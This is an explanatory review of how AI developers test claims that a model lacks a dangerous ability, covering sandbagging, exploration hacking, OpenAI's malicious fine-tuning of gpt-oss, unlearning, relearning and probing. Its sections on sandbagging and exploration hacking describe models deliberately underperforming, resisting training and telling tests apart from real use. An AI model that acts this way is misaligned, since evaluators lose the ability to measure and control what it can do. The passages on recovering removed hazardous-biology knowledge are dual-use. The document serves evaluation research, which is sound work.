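Demonstrations also improved some of the harmless models. A single demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the demonstration. So a jump in the score after training is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging.

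An inability claim doesn't need that diagnosis. If the score stays below the level of concern after training, it doesn't matter whether the original score was low because of sandbagging or a bad prompt. It also does no harm if training raises the score by more than sandbagging had lowered it. Oak's password unlocks only 13 points on capture-the-flag, so the 35-point rise greatly overstates the hidden capability, and a developer who relied on it would have been too cautious.

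The sample, however, is tiny. By the calculation behind the rule of three, recovering the ability of two sandbaggers out of two is compatible with a method that fails on up to 78% of sandbaggers. Greenblatt and colleagues' results make such a high failure rate unlikely for password-locked models. They are weaker evidence about models that sandbag for reasons of their own, and Taylor and colleagues warn that the abilities of such models may be harder to elicit. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, toy models that had underperformed from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later, though the number was still small.

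### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

The main public example of a developer using this argument comes from OpenAI, which released the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, researchers trained a nearly final version of the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattack. They call this *malicious fine-tuning*.

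OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, a good set-up for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as the adversary themselves, using the same training software as for the company's reasoning models.

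Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They also trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and 264 capture-the-flag challenges using a command line. They then compared the trained model with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

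On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one by a point and scored lower on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The argument has two steps. The first, that the fine-tuned model is no more capable than o3, has fairly good support. The second, that o3 is below the threshold, relies on OpenAI's earlier evaluation of o3, so any under-elicitation in that evaluation also affects the conclusion about gpt-oss.

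Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three Chinese models with published weights, to see how much it would add to what people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology. On SecureBio's tests, it led a DeepSeek model with web browsing by about three to five points. But the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models, which would presumably have improved too, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Without malicious fine-tuning or browsing, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

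They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. They also pointed out that such comparisons have a weakness, because a series of releases could each add only a little to the one before and together reach a dangerous level.

The upper bound is more trustworthy in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, scores rose substantially during training, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser, so the training clearly had an effect. In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Either the model had little untapped ability, or the training was poor at eliciting it.

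Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation, since gpt-oss had already had extensive training in using tools. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, but neither raised the score by more than four points. Yet many of the failures came from mismanaging time, misusing tools or giving up too early. Better scaffolding had fixed similar failures in the Naptime and InterCode-CTF experiments, and Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolding as one reason their results may be too low. They also estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

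Another gap is that reinforcement learning is better at improving how a model uses knowledge than at supplying missing facts, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's initial training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might gain more by training the model on the removed documents. BioRiskEval, a framework from the training data and evaluation company Scale AI, takes a similar approach by testing whether fine-tuning can recover harmful capabilities in models that were trained on biological data and have public weights.

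### When nobody can show the model a good answer

How much ability supervised fine-tuning recovers depends on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed the weaker one but often fell far short of their hidden ability, no matter how many demonstrations they got. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

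Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score attempts, but the model has to succeed occasionally. A common method has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with rewards above their group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts includes at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of 16, this is 1.6% if p is one in a thousand, so 1,000 problems would give about 16 groups with a success. If p is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 has one.

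A flat learning curve may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but training never got past what Li and Liu call a barrier. Greenblatt and colleagues saw the second case in mathematics. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults, but it did much worse in mathematics when the locked model's answers were so bad that there was hardly any success to reward.

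Both kinds of training become less reliable when a model can do things that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. Redwood Research suggests that this could happen for particular skills before it happens in general. For example, a model might identify who runs an anonymous account from its writing style and use that to work out whether it is being tested, while a hurried human tester would never think of this. Models can also succeed by methods that no person would choose. On one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the humans might have made them worse. However, people can spend a week preparing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes, and Redwood Research thinks this may postpone the general problem until models are far beyond human ability.

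*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested sandbagging models on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with supervisors too weak to check the answers fully. Encouragingly, training that combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably brought out the hidden ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out that the tasks were short and had a single step. Longer tasks would give a model many more chances to make deliberate mistakes that look accidental. The method also works only if the model can't tell training from real use.

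### When the model resists

A model that can tell it is in training might avoid making the successful attempts that reinforcement learning would reward. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. It looks the same as a lack of ability because the learning curve stays flat in both cases.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to behave this way and then tried to train the behaviour out of them. One experiment simulated, on a much smaller scale, OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss. Reinforcement learning improved an ordinary copy of the model, which shows that the training worked, but did not recover the resistant model's ability. Testers who saw only the resistant model could easily have mistaken its performance after training for an upper bound on its ability.

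Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples then recovered the ability within a few updates. This training doesn't rely on the model's own attempts, so a model can't resist it by refusing to explore. But the experimenters had complete, correct examples to train on, and they describe the result as a sanity check because evaluators of a real dangerous capability may not have such examples. The models had also learned to underperform through narrow training, and behaviour learned that way is probably easier to reverse than a tendency that arose by itself.

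They also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, though the experiments suggest these models are more able to plan this than inclined to do it. As a partial remedy, Redwood Research proposes that people suggest strategies for the model to try, check that it tries them, and write the correct actions themselves if its performance looks suspiciously poor. It also suggests that a model could interfere with supervised fine-tuning, but considers this speculative and likely to require very advanced abilities.

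### When better methods arrive later

Even if a model cannot resist training, someone else may later make it more capable. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after release. The testers' advantage over users also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, because the same money buys more training.

Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat the evaluation as methods improve, which works while the weights stay on their own secure computers. Before publishing the weights, a developer has to forecast how much elicitation will improve and leave a large enough margin. Wallace and colleagues had millions of dollars and an expert team, which provides some margin over most users in 2025, but their experiment does not measure how much capability a user could add with the methods of 2027.

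## Whether removed knowledge comes back, and what its return proves

Che and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned hazardous biology, and the best versions from three of the four methods regained most of their lost score. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, with the unlearning only blocking access to it, or the fine-tuning may have taught the models the subject again.

*Relearning* means fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns. What its return proves depends on the fine-tuning data. Unlearning uses a *forget set*, whose influence it should remove, and a *retain set*, whose influence it should keep. If testers fine-tune the model on the forget set and then ask about the same facts, even a model that never knew those facts would do well.

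*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents an unlearning method that resists reworded questions, jailbreak prompts and optimised suffixes, but the forgetting weakens when the model is fine-tuned on the forget set. This is a reasonable measure of what an attacker with the data could do, but it is hardly any evidence about what the weights still contained before fine-tuning, because the forget set supplies the removed material again.

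### Recovery from five or ten examples

When removed knowledge returns after very little training, it is harder to explain the return as the model learning the material anew. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model got 64.4% right. After unlearning with RMU, which trains a model to disturb its own activations when a prompt concerns a hazardous topic, it got 29.9%, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised its score to 62.4%.

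That gain is about 410 questions, and five examples could hardly contain the answers to all of them. Ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material, did nearly as well, at 61.6%.

Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse such questions, without unlearning. Its score rose from 27.9% to 57.3% after training on five examples from the forget set. A third copy, unlearned with a method called NPO, rose from 29.5% to 47.4%. All three copies recovered fully after training on 1,000 examples from the retain set. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, largely hides knowledge and leaves it in the weights.

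The argument relies on how fast the model relearns, and nobody knows what speed indicates hidden knowledge. Any model can learn biology from enough examples, so a tester needs some way to decide whether relearning it from five, 50 or 500 examples is fast enough to be evidence.

### Training on some removed facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They first define removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned and then unlearned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols:

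I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
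2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training group of 628 and a test group of 157.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training group.
5. Ask about the test group.

The training group contains nothing about the test group, so if the model produces the test facts again after training, its weights must still have held them. The training must have undone whatever was blocking them.

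Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using three sets of facts the model had learned in its initial training: years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions grouped by subject, and hazardous-knowledge questions with overlapping ones removed. They then gave the unlearned models and the original the same fine-tuning. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy on the test group. The historical dates came back even when RMU was set so strong that it ruined the model's other knowledge.

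The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it is a ratio of raw scores, which include correct guesses. If the original model got 80% of four-option questions right, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which would count as a "recovery" of 31%. A score of 88% of the original's would be 70.4%, which is 83% of the distance from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

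A fourth set, made up of random birth years for invented people, gave a different result. The researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove them, but after the other two methods recovery was below 35%, so the model was doing little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a short fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may overstate how well the unlearning method works. REBEL's tests use facts of this kind, about invented authors.

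Failing to recover the test group would not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method might block each fact separately, in a different part of the network. Unblocking some facts would then leave the others blocked. Deeb and Roger built a similar case. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, but training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This is some evidence that the test can detect hidden knowledge, but it comes from one artificial example.

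The design also works only for independent facts. Someone who relearns half of a programming course will do better on the other half, so a tester cannot split a skill into two independent parts.

### Unlearning that lasted

Some newer methods do much better on such tests. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, wrote 100 questions about five little-known historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to these questions while keeping its other answers close to the original model's. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on 15 rewordings of the question, both when asked alone and when asked after unrelated questions and answers.

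By that standard, a small Llama model could produce 76% of the answers before unlearning and 1% after 400 steps of JensUn. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 600 steps on the retain set, and the figure rose only to 3%. The same fine-tuning raised a model unlearned with an older method, GradDiff, from 1% to 53%, so the fine-tuning could bring facts back. JensUn's removal was less durable when the unlearning was shorter. After 200 steps instead of 400, fine-tuning on the retain set recovered 23%.

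They also ran a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's. They trained the model on the removed questions from two of the five subjects and asked it the 60 questions on the other three. It answered 3 after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Within one subject, Salem, they trained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. It then answered none of the remaining 18, 1 of the remaining 15 and 1 of the remaining 10.

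At the original rate of 76%, the model would once have known about 46 of the 60 answers, so nine is about a fifth of what it knew. Some of the nine may be lucky guesses, because the model gets many tries at each question and Singh and colleagues did not test a model that had never known the facts. The Salem sample is too small to show much, since one success in ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 39%.

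A better attack might also recover more. Singh and colleagues report their main relearning tests at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Deeb and Roger tried six and kept the best result. When Deeb and Roger searched even more settings, they recovered knowledge from a model designed to resist fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also tried *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely. It had revealed knowledge after some earlier unlearning methods, but revealed none in their tests. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, and they leave larger ones to future work.

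### Knowledge the model never had

Developers can also keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its initial training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, around 8% to 9% of the total. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

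O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks, and they resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier attempts at tamper resistance had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

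The table compares the amounts of training. The models, tests and kinds of training text differ, so only the large differences mean much.

| Model | What the testers trained it on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% on hazardous biology, against 64.4% originally |
| RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% on the same test |
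| Three methods (Deeb and Roger) | 628 removed facts | At least 88% of the original's accuracy on other removed facts |
| JensUn (Singh and colleagues) | 40 removed questions, for 1,000 steps | 9 of 60 other removed questions |
| Filtered from the start (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 300 million tokens on the removed subject | Substantial resistance throughout |

Any hazardous biology that a filtered model learns during fine-tuning is new to it, except for whatever slipped past the filter. The last row is therefore a rough guide to how much training a model needs to learn the subject for the first time. Zephyr-7B is about the same size, so if RMU had removed the subject from its weights, it should have needed far more than ten examples to relearn it.

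In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did while harming other abilities less, and it worked better as models grew. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that the filtered model is roughly as good at medicine as an ordinary one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. This figure measures how little the initial training taught the model and can't be compared directly with the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker would need.

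O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was put in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. So even if filtering leaves a model unable to produce something on its own, the same model may be able to produce it with web search.

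### When the test does the teaching

In the most serious objection to relearning tests, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that a test can add knowledge to a model and then count it as knowledge the model had retained.

Feng and colleagues' clearest evidence uses Phi-1.5, a small model released before the creation of a dataset about 200 invented authors, so it cannot have known anything about them. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly. They attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the dataset that connect one question with another. For example, the right option might tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, the same rise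 would have looked like the return of lost knowledge.

The way testers score the answers also matters. They can check which letter (A, B, C or D) the model assigns the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the answer texts. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with the hazardous biology questions, fine-tuned models returned to about the original accuracy when scored by letter, but the recovery was much less clear when scored by answer text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data, so an attacker who knows how the developer did the unlearning has an advantage.

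This objection is weaker against the RMU result than against studies that train on hundreds of similar questions and have no control. Phi-1.5 improved after training on at least 100 questions of the same kind as the test, whereas Zephyr-7B recovered nearly everything after ten examples on neighbouring subjects and stopped close to its original score. Accidental patterns could account for a few points of Zephyr-7B's recovery, but they are a poor explanation for a gain of more than 30. Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% as coming from five retain-set examples, but those five came from the forget set.

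### How much a prompt can hold

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had also attacked the RMU model without changing its weights. They searched for a string of 100 tokens to put before each question, using six questions to guide the search, and the best string raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed to give that many right answers with the information that such a string can hold:

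Answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Prompt: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15. Some argue that because the string of tokens has room for the answers, nobody can tell whether it reactivated old knowledge or supplied the answers.

The estimate of what the answers need is too high. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right with no information at all. The smallest amount of information per question that allows an accuracy of a on four equally likely options is

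2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/3]

For a = 0.55, this is about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The answers would therefore fit in the prompt about four times over, which makes the worry more serious.

The calculation shows only that the prompt had enough room for the answers. Any 100-token string from that vocabulary has a capacity of 1,500 bits, whatever its content. For the prompt to contain the answers, the search must have had a way to put them there. The six questions supplied at most 12 bits of answers. Łucki and colleagues did assume access to the original model, which could answer many of the other questions, so a source was available. However, the search scored each candidate string by its effect on those six questions, and nothing in the search favored strings that encoded answers to the other 1,267. The model would also have had to decode hundreds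 of answers from apparent gibberish. The prompt is therefore unlikely to have contained the answers, though the calculation does refute the claim that a prompt is too short to carry them.

Feng and colleagues tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge into a model. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it and seven of the questions to find a string to use as a prompt. Putting this string before the questions raised the score of an ordinary copy of the same model from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge. That is possible, but the result has the same ambiguity they criticise in others' work. The ordinary copy had never been through unlearning and already knew some biology, so the string may only have helped it use what it knew.

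Another of their results counts more heavily against the original attack. With Łucki and colleagues' string in front of the questions, the RMU model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time, but when it had to write out its answers, as it would for someone who wants usable instructions, only 26.3% were correct.

### A model that never saw the facts

The best reply to Feng and colleagues is a control experiment, such as their own test of Phi-1.5. The tester gives the same training to the unlearned model and to a comparable model that never saw the facts. If the unlearned model rises to 60% and the comparison model to 35%, reteaching and accidental patterns can explain the rise to 35%, and the remaining 25 points are evidence of knowledge that survived the unlearning.

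Deeb and Roger ran this control for their made-up birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test group after training on the others, so learning some birthdays helped very little with the rest. The high recovery after RMU is therefore convincing evidence that the birthdays were still in the weights.

For knowledge from a model's initial training, the control is much more expensive. No ordinary language model has been trained on text that omits only the events of the twentieth century, so for historical dates Deeb and Roger had to rely on the argument that learning one date does not help a model infer another. This is reasonable for the founding of an organisation and the year of an unrelated earthquake, but less certain for exam questions, where training on one subject may improve a model's guesses on another.

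Filtered models can provide the missing baseline. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs alongside an unfiltered model with the same architecture, and suggest using them to study unlearning. A tester could use unlearning to remove the hazardous biology from the unfiltered model, fine-tune it and a filtered model in the same way, and compare how fast each improves. The comparison would be fair only for hazardous biology and for models of that size.

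### Counting the bits that training supplies

A tester can also measure how much information the training supplied. If the model gains a lot of ability from very little information, it probably had most of that ability already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The measure builds on the idea that a prediction can shorten a message. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, a good code can transmit that answer in −log₂ p bits. At a probability of 25%, this takes 2 bits, and at 100% it takes none.

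Imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, both of them train their copies on it in the same way, and she sends the second answer using the updated model. Wrong predictions make for long messages. By the end, Bob has all the answers and an identical trained model. *Excess description length* (EDL) is the total length of Alice's messages, minus what it would cost to send answers to the same number of new questions with the finished model:

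EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over the n training examples. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ given question xᵢ, using the weights from just before the model trains on that example. L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to encode an answer to a new question, using the final weights θ*. The difference is the information the model took from the training answers and can apply to new questions.

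Suppose two models begin by guessing on four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the right option. The first is trained on five examples. Its first answer costs 2 bits, and the other four cost 0.5 bits each:

EDL = (2 + 4 × 0.5) − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits

The second needs 1,000 examples, and the cost falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.5, for an average of 1.25:

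EDL = 1,000 × 1.25 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 750 bits

Both models improved by the same amount. The first probably already had the ability and needed one example to indicate the task. The second had to learn the ability. If the training answers were random, each answer would take 2 bits to encode both before and after training, and the EDL would be zero however long the training went on.

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports experiments in which drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues manipulated the cause directly by first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation, which reduced the information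 it then needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

A related approach limits the number of weights that training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands of weights closes 95% of it. Even tens of thousands of weights are a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

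If each weight is a 32-bit number, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, and probably far fewer in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would give 200 bits. This is only a rough guide, because they measured whole models rather than small adjustments to a trained one. Two hundred bits seems too few to hold knowledge of a subject, but an instruction to answer in a certain format would fit easily, and some of the gap that these weights closed may have been due to format.

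For an inability claim, a low EDL is more informative than a high one. If a few bits are enough to produce the ability, the model was almost certainly close to having it already. A high EDL may mean that the model lacked the ability, that the training was inefficient, or that someone had altered the model to make fine-tuning slow. A better training method could lower the figure. EDL is also averaged over all the test questions, so a narrow but dangerous ability might barely affect it. For example, a rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only one question in 100 yields an average gain of 0.01 bits per question. Finally, EDL counts only the information in the answers, so it leaves out anything the questions themselves reveal.

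Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. They admit their way of counting bits is rough. EDL is a better way to count them for fine-tuning, though Donoway and colleagues have so far worked it out only for supervised training. In the schema for inability claims, the injection budget would be one more part of B.

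### Why the distinction matters to some people and not to others

Someone who wants to misuse a model cares only about how much effort it takes to get the ability. If ten examples restore a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, the attacker has that knowledge, whether the examples revealed it or taught it. The difference matters only because revealing usually takes less effort. A fact that returns after five examples is within the model's accessible support under almost any budget that allows training. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing knowledge if it is hard enough to access, but they point out that developers tend to overestimate how hard that is.

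The risk of misuse depends partly on whether the attacker must already have the facts. An attack that trains on the forget set, like the one that weakened BLADE, requires the data that the developer wanted to keep from people. Someone who has that data gains little from a model that repeats it, but may still benefit from one that can explain it and apply it to a new problem. An attack that needs only general biology is much more worrying, because anyone can find a textbook. A developer assessing misuse should therefore report what data, computation and expertise the attacker needed, and can leave open whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

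A court or a data regulator may have to ask what the weights contained before anyone tampered with them. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which has memorised a book might itself be a copy, but their argument is about the model as the developer distributed it. Teaching the model the book afterwards would show nothing about that earlier version. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to request the deletion of their personal data. Singh and colleagues read such rules as requiring that nobody can recover the information. Whether the law requires this is a legal question, but on any reading, finding data that the test itself supplied is no evidence that the developer failed to delete it.

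Deeb and Roger's design can be adapted to a single person. Suppose a developer has tried to remove several hundred people's addresses from a model, including one woman's. A tester trains the model on the other people's addresses and then asks for hers. The training contains nothing about where she lives, so a model that had lost her address could only guess. If it is right on most attempts, the address was still in the weights.

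If the model does not produce the address, the regulator can conclude less, because another method might still bring it out. Measurements of the model's internals may help predict whether the address will return, but they also have limits. The alternative is *exact unlearning*, which means obtaining the same model that training without the person's data would have produced. The simplest way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. The evidence for removal is then the record of the training data, and the remaining doubts are whether the developer found every copy of the address and whether the model could infer it from other information.

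## Looking for the ability inside the model

Testers who have the weights can run the model and look for an address in its activations, without waiting for it to appear in the output. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes can find information that a model practically never outputs, so they are good for refuting some inability claims. When a probe finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret.

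### How a probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish questions about dangerous viruses from other questions.

1. Collect a few thousand questions and label each one "virus" or "other".
2. Run the model on each question and save the activations at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the saved activations, without changing the model's weights.
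4. Measure the probe's accuracy on questions left out of the training.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

P("virus") = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns in step 3, and g squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. More powerful probes have one or two hidden layers of their own.

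If half the questions are about viruses and the probe correctly classifies 95% of new questions, something in the activations separates the two kinds. It may not be the difference the tester meant to detect, and the model may not use it.

### When the probe does the learning

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes labeled about 97% of words correctly. That could mean ELMo's activations encode grammar, or that the probes had learned the parts of speech from their own training labels.

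Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects grammar encoded in the model or the probe's own ability to learn the task. They gave every word a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

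| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of this size did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

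Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In real language, a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Its own method scored 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other experiments pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which is the same kind of accounting as excess description length. If a probe has to learn a lot from the labels, the message is long, even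 if the probe's final accuracy is high.

Researchers still use controls, often to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two small models to predict which internal states from a written-out solution will work when copied into another run. States from early in the solution work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat its control by detecting position alone. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls.

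A probe that learns the task itself can falsely suggest that the model has the ability. If a tester trains a powerful probe on biology questions, the probe may learn some biology, and the tester may then wrongly conclude that the model still has knowledge that unlearning removed. Relearning tests have the same problem, because the training may reteach the model.

### Information that the model doesn't use

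A probe can also succeed on information that plays no part in the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, points out that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

One test is to delete the information and see whether the output changes. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, the tester replaces the activations h with

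h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

which removes everything the probe could read along that direction. If the model then does much worse at a task, it was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the tester can't conclude that the information was unused, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere or another route to the same answer.

Whether it matters that a model uses the information in its weights depends on the claim. A regulator who wants to know whether the weights still contain somebody's address may not care whether the model uses it. Someone worried about attack code does care, though perhaps less if outsiders can fine-tune the model, since further training might connect unused information to the output.

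### What a failed probe rules out

Barez and colleagues list "the probe scored badly, so the property is not encoded" among the inappropriate uses of probing. The model may encode the property in a form that the probe can't detect.

Suppose half the questions given to a model are about viruses, and one activation is 0 for ordinary questions and either +1 or −1, equally often, for questions about viruses. Squaring the activation classifies every question correctly. But a linear probe that gives the activation a positive weight gains on the +1 cases and loses on the −1 cases, so the best it can do is ignore the activation and guess.

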